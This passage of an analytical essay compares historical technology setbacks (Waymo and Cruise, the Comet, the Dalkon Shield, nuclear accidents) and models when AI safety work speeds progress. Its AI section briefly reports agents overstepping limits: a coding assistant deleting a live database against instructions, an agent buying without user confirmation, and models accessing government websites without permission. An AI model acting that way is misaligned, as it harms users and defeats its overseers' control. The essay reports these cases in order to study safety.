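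Waymo's worst regulatory trouble of 2026 came from how its cars handled roadworks. It stopped freeway rides nationwide in May after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), and freeway rides gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it from freeways starting 11 November, although nobody had been hurt. Waymo again stopped freeway rides in every state.

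The ban did not cover ordinary streets, where Waymo still provides its half a million rides a week. Between the two freeway stoppages, it also opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It is too early to know how much the second stoppage will slow Waymo.

### Driver assistance, Tesla and China

Many more people use *driver assistance* than ride in robotaxis. These systems can steer and brake, but the driver must stay alert. A Tesla driver died while using Autopilot in Florida in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash, and other deaths followed. In 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to improve how Autopilot checks that drivers are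 paying attention. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over another fatal crash.

Tesla still started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. In September 2026, Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox were expanding their robotaxi services, although some riders reported sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes (Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).

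China had a similar shock in March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and burned, killing three students. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on as it approached roadworks. It warned the driver, who took over only seconds before the crash. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as self-driving and not to test unfinished features on customers. It also tightened control over software updates, and in September it proposed mandatory safety standards.

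The new rules slowed some releases, but in December 2025 the ministry approved China's first two car models that may drive themselves in limited conditions without the driver watching the road. Three months after the crash, Xiaomi still received about 289,000 orders for its next model within an hour.

Chinese robotaxi services also kept growing. By October 2025 the internet company Baidu was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week, which Waymo had reached in April. If the Tempe crash had delayed American companies by several years, we might expect China, where the crash attracted less attention, to be well ahead. The similar ride numbers are only weak evidence against such a delay, because Chinese companies started later and could learn from American ones.

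### The missed forecasts

The simplest argument for a long delay is that companies had promised self-driving cars much sooner. Ford, Lyft and GM all made forecasts that failed. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fleet of taxis without steering wheels by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2017 GM planned to launch robotaxis in large cities in 2019.

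Waymo's forecast failed too, although its cars had not killed anyone and Arizona had imposed no new rules on it. When it announced the Jaguar order in 2018, just after the Tempe crash, it said that the 20,000 cars would arrive within the first two years of production and could provide a million trips a day. In 2026 its recall covered nearly 3,800 vehicles, and it provided about 71,000 rides a day, a fourteenth of that number. These forecasts are therefore a bad guide to what would have happened without the crashes.

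Experts already knew why the forecasts were too optimistic. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. Kalra and Paddock had shown that road tests alone could take decades to prove such cars safe. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, four months before the crash, to concentrate on development. Its car's failure to track a woman with a bicycle resulted from the same technical problem that held up the other companies.

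### How long a delay

The best argument that the crashes caused a substantial delay starts with the loss of Uber and Cruise, which had thousands of employees between them. Their absence left fewer cars on the road. Pennsylvania's permits took extra work, and opponents in San Francisco could point to a victim. The crashes may also have made the surviving companies more cautious, which is harder to measure. Waymo had tested cars with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix since 2017, but did not open such rides to the general public until October 2020. In early 2019 it was the only company with a California permit to test without an operator, and it had not used the permit when the NTSB reported that November. Waymo may have waited because of the Tempe crash, or because its cars weren't ready.

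We can put a rough upper limit on how much losing Cruise delayed the growth of self-driving rides. Suppose, generously, that Cruise would have provided as many rides as Waymo without taking any of Waymo's customers. Total rides would then have been twice as high, so the delay is the time it takes rides to double, which is ln(2)/ln(g) years if they grow by a factor of g each year. That is about five months at Waymo's 2024 growth rate (a factor of 5.7) and about 16 months at 70% a year, which is closer to the 2026 rate.

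The true figure is probably well below 16 months, because Cruise already had safety problems and was losing enormous sums, and some of its passengers would otherwise have used Waymo. Including some extra caution after Tempe, the crashes most plausibly delayed American robotaxis by between a few months and a year. This estimate is a judgement, and it would be too low if Tempe alone kept Waymo from opening its driverless service a year or two earlier.

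The opposite view is that the failures helped the technology by moving the market to its most careful large company. Uber had cut back on supervision to run more cars, and Cruise had kept quiet about the dragging, so either might have caused another scandal if it had stayed. Waymo had already spent years on driverless testing and had the permits to take over. Passengers were probably safer with Waymo, though nobody can measure how safe Cruise's cars would have become after three more years of work.

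But Waymo's success does not show that the market needed fewer competitors. A second large company might have lowered fares, opened more cities or kept serving freeways when Waymo could not. Waymo ended its freeway rides in all five areas that had them, from Miami to San Francisco, because of a weakness in how its cars handle roadworks.

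## What made some setbacks large and others small

Waymo's service grew almost sixfold in the year after Cruise's crash, while gene therapy companies were still cutting research years after Jesse Gelsinger died. Five conditions might explain why some technologies lose more than others, and each makes a prediction:

1. The whole class shares the fault. Every maker should then suffer until somebody fixes it. If only one product has the fault, customers should switch to the others.
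2. No safer version is at hand. The delay should last about as long as it takes to develop one.
3. A good substitute exists outside the class. Use should fall further and recover more slowly, because people lose little by leaving.
4. One regulator or a few funders can stop everyone. Work should then stop suddenly and everywhere. If many organisations decide independently, some should carry on.
5. Few people yet benefit from the technology. It should have few defenders and little record of safe use to weigh against the failure.

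Gene therapy in 1999 met several of these conditions at once, so it does little to show which ones mattered. Three other technologies are better tests. The first jet airliner met most of the conditions, yet jets soon came into wide use. Americans stopped using not only a dangerous contraceptive but also the safer alternatives already on sale. After the same nuclear accident, some countries closed their reactors while others built more.

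### The Comet

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, the world's first jet airliner, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21, and airlines stopped flying the Comet.

The two Comets failed because of metal fatigue. Pressurising the cabin stretches an aircraft's skin on every flight, and the repeated stretching can start cracks and make them grow. In the Comet, the stress concentrated around openings in the fuselage. De Havilland had pressurised a test section more than 16,000 times, equivalent to about 40,000 hours of flying, without discovering the danger, but the two aircraft failed after far fewer flights. This counts as an early failure because even careful engineers did not yet understand the fault.

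Jets should have suffered a large setback, because fatigue could threaten any pressurised jet, no safer jet airliner was in service, few people had ever flown in one, and passengers could return to propeller aircraft. Britain did suffer one, as the redesigned Comet 4 entered service only in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's 707, and de Havilland built just 114 Comets of all versions.

But jet travel as a whole recovered quickly. The Soviet airline Aeroflot began flying the Tupolev Tu-104 in September 1956, so the world had no jet passenger service for about 29 months. Most travellers probably lost much less time, because the first jet they could have expected to board was a 707 or one of its American rivals. Boeing flew the 707's prototype in July 1954, three months after the second crash, though a successful Comet might have pushed the Americans to move faster. Manufacturers also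 learned from the Comet's faults, and those lessons may have prevented later accidents.

The best explanation for the quick recovery is that British authorities could ground the Comet but could not stop Boeing or Tupolev from developing jets. Boeing also had a customer that did not depend on nervous passengers, because the US Air Force ordered tankers in 1954 based on the prototype for the 707. Propeller aircraft were an adequate substitute only until airlines could buy a reliable jet. When two 707s crashed in 1959, one on a training flight and the other on an acceptance flight, airlines kept flying the rest.

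Britain might have lost its lead anyway. The first Comets had 36 seats, while a 707 could carry well over 100 passengers.

### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield was an intrauterine device (IUD), a small object that a doctor places in the uterus to prevent pregnancy. The American company A.H. Robins began selling it in 1971, when such devices did not need FDA approval. Fear of the contraceptive pill helped its sales. Senate hearings on the pill's safety in 1970 led many women to switch to IUDs, according to Hubacher in *The Checkered History and Bright Future of Intrauterine Contraception*. Kerger, Bernal and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* that by 1974 about 2 million women had used the Shield and it had roughly half the American market.

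The Shield's string was made of many fine threads, and bacteria could travel along it into the uterus. Some women developed pelvic infections, which can cause infertility, and some died after infected miscarriages. Robins suspended American sales in 1974.

Other IUDs, such as the Lippes Loop and the Copper 7, had a single-thread string that did not carry this danger, and *LARC methods* describes them as part of the same American market. Use of every kind of IUD still collapsed. If shared faults and a lack of safer versions determined the size of a setback, we would expect women to have switched to another IUD.

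| Year | Share of American contraceptive users with an IUD |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 10% |
| 1976 (married women only) | 9.3% |
| 1982 | 7.1% |
| 1988 | 2% |
| 1995 | 0.8% |
| 2002 | 2% |
| 2006–08 | 5.5% |
| 2013 | over 10% |

The figures up to 2008 come from Kerger and colleagues, and the last from *The Levonorgestrel Intrauterine System*.

The steepest fall came between 1982 and 1988, long after the Shield had left the market. An IUD can stay in place for years, so women who kept the one they had may have hidden part of the earlier fall. But Robins also went bankrupt in 1985 under hundreds of thousands of legal claims, and other manufacturers, fearing the same, withdrew their products. By 1986 only one IUD remained on the American market. In 1982, 2.2 million American women were still using IUDs, so the manufacturers did not leave for lack of customers.

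Hubacher also blames research that linked IUDs in general to infection and infertility. The early studies used unsuitable comparison groups and did not allow for differences in sexual behaviour, so they exaggerated the risk. This is a serious rival explanation, because women and doctors who believed those results had reason to avoid even the better IUDs. It can't explain the whole American decline, though, because European doctors could also read the two most important studies, one of which was British.

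Hubacher reports that IUDs made up 9% to 24% of contraceptive use in Italy, Spain, Poland, Germany and Denmark. Sonfield's *Popularity Disparity* gives 27% for Norway in 2006. Europeans had rarely used the Shield and were less likely to sue, and copper IUDs had stayed on the European market. Egypt, Mexico, Turkey and Vietnam made the copper IUD central to their family planning programmes in the 1980s, as it was disappearing from the United States.

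The setback lasted longer than people's memory of the Shield. In 2007, directors of American family planning clinics told Sonfield that most women and younger doctors knew little about it. But a generation of doctors had little practice inserting IUDs. A 1997 study found that more than four in ten chief residents in family practice programmes had no training in inserting them. In a survey of gynaecologists that Hubacher cites, 95% thought copper IUDs were safe, yet 20% had not inserted any IUD in the previous year.

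American IUD use took about 40 years to return to its 1970 share, but the Shield does not account for all of that time. IUDs were expensive upfront, many insurers did not cover them, and Americans often chose sterilisation instead. A new hormonal IUD that makes periods lighter, introduced in 2001, also contributed much to the recovery. Still, American use in 1995 would have been about 11 times higher if it had matched the lowest rate among Hubacher's five European countries. This is the strongest case of a failure setting back a whole class of devices for decades.

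### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Nearby residents received less radiation on average than they would get from natural sources in two days, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). Orders for nuclear power stations in the United States had almost stopped by the time of the accident, as the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows, although many people believe that the accident ended their construction.

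| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Annual orders fell by 95% between 1973 and 1978. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before the year of the accident.

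In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) attribute most of nuclear power's decline to economics. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to around 3% after the oil crises of the 1970s. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak, but by 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little use for new power stations of any kind. Builders had also started some reactors with only a tenth of the design finished, which led to expensive changes.

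Interest made every delay costlier. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that building a reactor took about seven years in 1970 and twelve by the time of the accident. Suppose a utility borrows the same total in equal yearly instalments on either schedule. When the reactor opens, the utility owes 1.27 times what it borrowed if construction took seven years at 8% interest, and 2.42 times if it took twelve years at 15%. The slower reactor therefore costs 90% more, even if concrete, steel and labour cost the same. American interest rates peaked at around 20% soon after the accident.

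Poberejsky and Gex put much more of the blame on Three Mile Island. They estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident, based on a synthetic control comparison with other countries. Their best evidence is that from 1980 to 1984 utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with only three before the accident. A company loses far more money by abandoning a half-built reactor than by cancelling an order before construction starts, and new safety rules after the accident raised the cost of finishing.

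But high interest rates and spare capacity were hurting utilities in the same years. Reactors ordered in the mid-1970s would have opened in the 1980s, so the collapse in orders alone would have left the United States behind countries that kept ordering. The estimate of 200 reactors also comes from a model in which American reactors would have become about three times as powerful and nuclear energy would have supplied 94% of the country's electricity, instead of 18%. That is hard to believe, because the industry received only two orders in the year before the accident.

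The economic explanation also has a weakness. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) covered 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that interest rates, inflation and national income had no significant effect on reactor construction. Energy consumption did have an effect, which fits the point about slowing demand. The paper found no significant worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, although an earlier study by Fuhrmann did.

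The accident probably led utilities to cancel some half-built reactors and made an early revival of orders less likely. But the use of nuclear power kept growing because American utilities finished many of the reactors they had already begun. The number in operation rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and their share of the country's electricity rose from 11% to 19%.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

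The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse, and Csereklyei found that it did reduce reactor construction worldwide. In some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Italy voted in 1987 to close all its nuclear power stations. Finland stopped building new ones but had started again by 2005.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared growth in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. Growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year in democracies, depending on the method, and by at most 0.3 in other countries. They argue that fossil fuel companies used the public's fear to turn politicians against a competitor. After the accident, American politicians who received more money from those companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power. Qian (2023),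 in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, as we would expect if a good substitute makes a setback worse.

The number of operating reactors, however, is slow to reflect events. A reactor that opened in 1987 had usually been under construction for years. The United States had received no new orders since 1978, so its number of operating reactors would have stopped growing around 1990 even without Chernobyl. Some of the difference between democracies and other countries may therefore come from the drop in orders in the 1970s.

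The Fukushima accident in Japan is a better test of whether people react to a fault that all reactors share. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami up to 14 metres high came over the 5.7-metre sea wall at the Fukushima Daiichi power station and flooded the emergency generators. The cooling system failed and three reactor cores melted. The Onagawa power station was closer to the earthquake and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely. The accident was therefore due to a badly protected site rather than a weakness common to all reactors.

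Germany reacted to the Fukushima accident as though its own reactors were in similar danger. After three days the government cancelled plans to extend their lives, and within three months it had committed to closing them all by 2022. Japan suspended operations at its 54 reactors. Yet *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020) counts more than 60 reactors under construction worldwide, despite strong opposition in many wealthy Western countries.

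China accounted for nine of the ten reactor construction starts in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* puts the total at eleven, also with nine in China. The world's reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, and Asian output was about two and a half times its 2012 level, IntelliNews reports in *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). That comparison overstates Asia's growth because most of Japan's reactors were switched off in 2012.

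Germany had decided in 2000 to leave nuclear power and had reversed that decision only shortly before the Fukushima accident, so its reaction was partly a return to an old plan. In the United States, companies applied between 2007 and 2009 to build 31 new reactors but completed only two, in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand were at least as important as fear. The estimated cost of the Georgia reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, according to Makarin and colleagues, who put recent Chinese reactors at about $2 billion each.

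### The cases side by side

The delays and levels of confidence in the next table are judgements based on the evidence for each case. "Confidence" means confidence that the failure itself caused a delay.

| Failure | Was the fault shared? | What fell | How long | Main rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy deaths and leukaemia, 1999–2003 | Partly | Company research | About 1–3 years | Immature vectors, stock market crash | Medium |
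| Hospital ordering systems, 2002–05 | Mostly not | Use at Cedars-Sinai, perhaps adoption elsewhere | A few months nationally | High costs, paper records | Low |
| Uber and Cruise crashes, 2018 and 2023 | Partly | Testing and service at the two firms | A few months to a year | Immature software, heavy losses | Medium |
| Comet, 1954 | Partly | Jet service, British sales | Up to 29 months for jets | Larger American aircraft | High for Britain, medium for jets |
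| Dalkon Shield, 1974 | No | American use of all IUDs | Decades | Flawed studies, other methods | High |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partly | Reactors under construction | Unclear | Slow demand, interest rates | Medium for half-built reactors, low for orders |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Mainly by one Soviet design | New reactors, mostly in democracies | 10–30 years in some regions | Earlier fall in orders | Medium |
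| Fukushima, 2011 | Only by badly protected sites | Use in Japan and Germany | More than a decade | Germany's earlier plan to leave | High in those two countries |

### Which conditions survive

The explanation that fits best is that setbacks were large when one decision, or one common threat, could stop everyone. Jets, robotaxis and reactors kept spreading because someone beyond the reach of the regulator that intervened carried on. No common regulator ordered American IUD makers out of the market, but they all faced the same courts and chose to leave. European makers did not, and women there kept using IUDs. The explanation should therefore cover lawsuits and suppliers as well as regulators and funders.

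Explaining a setback's size by the companies that left the market risks circular reasoning, because companies also leave as a result of a setback, once their customers have gone. The IUD makers are good evidence because they left while millions of women still used their products. The companies that left gene therapy are weaker evidence because they had almost nothing to sell.

Substitutes matter too, but nearly every new technology has one. Passengers could return to propeller aircraft or to taxis with human drivers. The size of the setback seems to depend on how much people lose by going back. An airline that gave up jets would have lost passengers to faster competitors, whereas a household can't tell whether its electricity comes from uranium or coal. Kerger and colleagues describe a drug that patients had much to lose by giving up. Tysabri, a powerful treatment for multiple sclerosis,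 left the American market in February 2005 after three patients developed a dangerous brain infection and one of them died. The FDA allowed it back in June 2006 with close monitoring. Sales then grew more slowly than the maker had hoped, but patients did not have to wait decades for the drug. Substitutes can't explain why Americans gave up IUDs and Europeans did not, because Europeans had the pill as well.

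A shared fault is a good reason to distrust other products, but whether products share a fault doesn't reliably predict how large a technology's setback will be. Other IUDs lacked the Dalkon Shield's string, and German reactors did not face a tsunami, yet both technologies suffered setbacks. Metal hip implants better fit the prediction that shared faults lead to larger setbacks. After the maker DePuy recalled one model in Australia in 2009, surgeons in England and Wales quickly stopped using every brand. Kerger and colleagues, who work for consulting firms, treat this as an example of stigma. But their own figures show that the share of metal implants needing replacement within three years had risen about fourfold, so the surgeons may have been right to stop using them.

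The Comet and the Dalkon Shield both contradict the idea that a setback is larger when no safer version exists. Jets recovered even though airlines had no safer jet in 1954, and women abandoned IUDs even though safer ones were available. A better product does seem to help a technology return, as AAV did for gene therapy and hormonal models did for IUDs.

The evidence is mixed on whether failures do less damage to a technology when more people already benefit from it. Gene therapy withstood the deaths of 2025 much better than those around 2000, when it had cured almost nobody. But the setbacks to jets and robotaxis were small even though few people had flown in a jet by 1954 or ridden in a robotaxi by 2023. The setback to IUDs was large, although about one in ten American contraceptive users had an IUD when the Dalkon Shield failed.

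With so few cases, patterns would appear even if none of the conditions mattered. Suppose three of the six technologies had large setbacks. There are 20 ways to choose three cases from six, so an irrelevant condition that is present in three of them has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the large setbacks exactly. If we try five such conditions, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (19/20)^5, or about 23%. Five conditions can also combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example among the six cases.

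Selection bias is a problem here too, because all the cases are famous. Knowing how each one ended can also influence judgements about whether a fault was "partly" shared or a substitute was "good". In a fair test, people would rate these conditions without knowing what happened next.

### Whether concealment matters more than harm

The amount of harm is a poor predictor of the size of a setback. The Pittsburgh hospital had about 21 excess deaths, yet order entry spread with little delay. Gelsinger's was a single death, and the Comet crashes killed 56 people. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's physical health.

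At first, concealment looks like a better predictor of a setback's size. Cruise lost its permits after it failed to tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The University of Pennsylvania's researchers had not reported earlier side effects, and their institute lost its programme. A.H. Robins went bankrupt after women sued it, accusing the company of hiding the Dalkon Shield's dangers. In contrast, the Pittsburgh doctors shared their bad results, and the Seattle hospital learned from them.

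In these examples, though, concealment mainly affected the organisation responsible. Waymo grew after Cruise's deception. Investigators openly explained the Comet's failure, which helped De Havilland's competitors, but De Havilland still lost its lead. Openness may help a technology most by letting other people fix the fault, whether or not it makes the public more forgiving.

Chernobyl is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that concealment turns people against a whole technology. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the accident. According to GZERO Media (2026), the cover-up destroyed public faith in the government's promise of openness. But reactor growth fell most in democracies, whose governments had not hidden the accident. Soviet citizens had less power to stop construction, so the number of reactors may not reflect their anger.

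Broken promises can do similar damage even without a cover-up. Koomey and Hultman argue that Three Mile Island hurt the American nuclear industry partly because the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. The industry lost more credibility in 1981, when engineers discovered that builders at the Diablo Canyon power station in California had reversed pipes needed for earthquake protection.

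The link between concealment and large setbacks may also be partly an illusion. Journalists, lawyers and regulators search company files much harder after a scandal than after a minor accident, so they find more hidden information in the cases that already went badly. Successful cover-ups also cause no backlash. The girl's death in Shanghai caused none until journalists revealed it.

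## The argument that AI safety work speeds progress

Safety work takes time that developers could spend on making AI more capable, so many people assume that it slows AI down. But if an early disaster would set AI back by years, preventing one could save more time than the work takes. This argument has four premises:

1. Without safety work, AI has a substantial chance of causing an early disaster.
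2. A disaster would delay AI as a class, not only the firm responsible.
3. Safety work makes a disaster less likely.
4. The delay it avoids is longer than the time it costs.

An early 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal about law and national security, argued to the US government that AI safety work speeds progress. The government was reportedly planning to dismantle its AI Safety Institute at the time. The article said that for a technology as powerful as AI, "breaking things is the surest way to ...". It compared AI with nuclear power and warned that a single large disaster could "stall innovation".

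Tangermann's *Blast Radius* reports that The Economist found some leaders of AI companies worried about a Chernobyl-style event that would turn the public against AI, a fear similar to Michael Wooldridge's Hindenburg warning. NDTV quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that one AI chief executive had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. That executive also expected a disaster to change the course of the whole industry, but hoped for that change.

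### When the work pays for itself

Let p0 be the chance of a disaster without the safety work and p1 the chance with it. A disaster would delay AI by D years, and the work itself costs c years. The average delay is p0 × D without the work and p1 × D + c with it, so the work speeds AI up on average if

(p0 − p1) × D > c

Suppose safety work delays progress by half a year and cuts the chance of a disaster from 30% to 10%. If a disaster would cause a five-year delay, the work avoids one year of delay on average, a net gain of half a year. If a disaster would cause a one-year delay, the work avoids only 0.2 years on average, a net loss of 0.3 years. The work breaks even if a disaster would cause a delay of 2.5 years (0.5/0.2).

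The next table compares this with less effective work that costs the same but cuts the chance only to 25%. The less effective work breaks even at ten years.

| Delay a disaster would cause | Average gain if the chance falls to 10% | Average gain if it falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.3 years | −0.45 years |
| 2.5 years | 0 | −0.375 years |
| 5 years | 0.5 years | −0.25 years |
| 10 years | 1.5 years | 0 |

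Even when safety work saves time on average, it usually looks like a waste afterwards. If a disaster would cause a five-year delay, the more effective work has a 20% chance of preventing one and saving 4.5 years. It has an 80% chance of losing half a year, either because no disaster was coming or because one happens anyway. A company that judges its safety team by what happened last year will therefore tend to undervalue it.

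The condition leaves out work that makes a disaster less damaging rather than less likely. Just Security recommended a central system for reporting AI incidents and plans for how government and industry would respond to a crisis. With good records, officials could restrict the product at fault instead of everything called AI. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 30% but the delay it caused fell from five years to three, the average delay would fall by 0.6 years, enough to justify half a year of work.

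The condition also treats a disaster as either prevented or not, but some safety work may only postpone one. The saving is then smaller, unless the later disaster does less damage.

### Whether safety work prevents disasters

Nobody can measure p0 or p1 for a kind of disaster that has not happened yet. Just Security's examples are hackers exploiting hidden weaknesses in AI-written software, and AI helping many more people make biological weapons. Tests can show whether a model could help someone make such a weapon, but testing reduces the danger only if the company then adds safeguards or holds the model back.

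The evidence about smaller failures is better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several by *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. In both cases, the developers had assessed the agent as capable.

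These failures suggest that ordinary testing misses faults that more thorough testing might catch, which supports the third premise for common errors. They are much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. A company can run its agent thousands of times on copies of databases to see whether it deletes them, but it has no comparable way to learn how often people would succeed in using its model to build a weapon.

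The 30% and 10% in the example are only illustrations. People who accept the argument often disagree far more about these two numbers than about the formula, and no existing evidence would settle the disagreement.

### Harm from chatbots while use grew

The second premise is easier to test, because people have already blamed chatbots for deaths. The best-known case is Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

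Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the service running, and said it would otherwise wind the platform down.

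Total use of AI kept growing throughout. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. In September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported a company total of 1.2 billion. The day before that announcement, OpenAI had apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

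Use might have grown even faster without the harm, but we can estimate how much difference that would make. If the two user figures are roughly comparable, use grew by about 50% in a year. Suppose bad publicity had cost OpenAI a tenth of the users it would otherwise have had. The delay would then be

ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.5) ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months. Even a loss that large would be a short delay for a technology growing this fast, and there is no sign that it happened.

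Supporters of the second premise can reply that no harm has yet been large enough. Each death affected one family, the companies could dispute what had caused it, and most users had never treated a chatbot as a companion. Just Security wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet caused "significant and widespread harm". Nothing so far shows how people would respond to a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country.

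That reply is reasonable, but it can make the premise impossible to disprove. If use recovers after the next incident, supporters can say that incident was too small as well. They would need to state in advance how large a disaster has to be to have a lasting effect. Size is also a poor guide, since the Dalkon Shield set back a whole class of contraceptives for decades, while much deadlier failures in other fields had little lasting effect.

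A more testable version is that a disaster would delay AI if it led to a decision, or a shared threat such as lawsuits, that could stop nearly every developer. This fits the earlier cases better, and the executive quoted by Russell seems to have meant it. But no single government can stop AI everywhere. Just Security warned that an American slowdown after an incident could let China "leapfrog" the United States. If so, the disaster would delay American AI much more than AI as a whole. That delay might still matter greatly to an American company or official, but D would be smaller for anyone interested in when the technology arrives anywhere.

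The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than Just Security suggests. The article cites a statistical link between Three Mile Island and a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but Csereklyei found no significant worldwide effect. The evidence that Chernobyl had an effect is stronger. Even so, people who use AI every day at work would miss it far more than households miss nuclear electricity.

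The chatbot cases are therefore good evidence that not every visible harm will set AI back by years, but weak evidence about a catastrophe that kills many people at once. After such a catastrophe, a delay of more than 2.5 years in one country is quite possible, but a worldwide delay that long would require competing governments to react in the same way.

### Who pays for a safer technology

Even if safety work speeds up AI as a whole, it may not be worth the delay for any one company. Suppose five equal firms are developing AI, and a disaster would delay all of them by five years. Each can do safety work that delays its own products by half a year and lowers the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points. This work spares each firm an average of 0.2 years of delay, or one year across all five, but the firm that does it loses half a year.

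One firm's work then saves every firm an average of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 years. That firm spends 0.5 years on the work, so it loses 0.3 years overall, while its four rivals each gain 0.2 without doing any. If all five do the work, each spends half a year and saves one, a net gain of half a year. Yet each would do better still by leaving the work to the others, which economists call *free riding*.

Companies have some reason to pay for safety themselves. Uber and Cruise left the robotaxi business after their crashes, while Waymo grew. A firm that thinks a disaster of its own would ruin it will spend money to prevent one. But it will spend less than would be best for the industry, because it ignores the losses its disaster would cause to others.

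Just Security concluded that private action alone would probably be insufficient. Governments can require every firm to do safety work, and proposals for companies to pace AI together could also stop less careful firms from gaining an advantage. Either approach increases c, because the delay then applies to everyone. If only one firm pauses for safety and a rival releases something similar in the meantime, the technology as a whole loses little time.

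Some safety work causes no delay because different people can do it while development continues, but other work has to be finished before release. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users. In regulated fields, where public test data are scarce, some teams had spent months collecting test examples and having experts label them. A team that will not release an agent without such tests has to wait for them, but it can then improve and sell the product with more confidence.

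### Training from human feedback

Safety research can also speed up AI progress without preventing any disaster, if it makes products more useful. In that case, c in the formula is smaller and may be negative.

People argue most about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he saw it as a first step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

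Some people who worry about AI risk concluded that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had done more harm than good because it made AI profitable sooner. Christiano disputed this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that training a model to imitate good conversations worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and designed for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good the models had become.

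Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since 2020.

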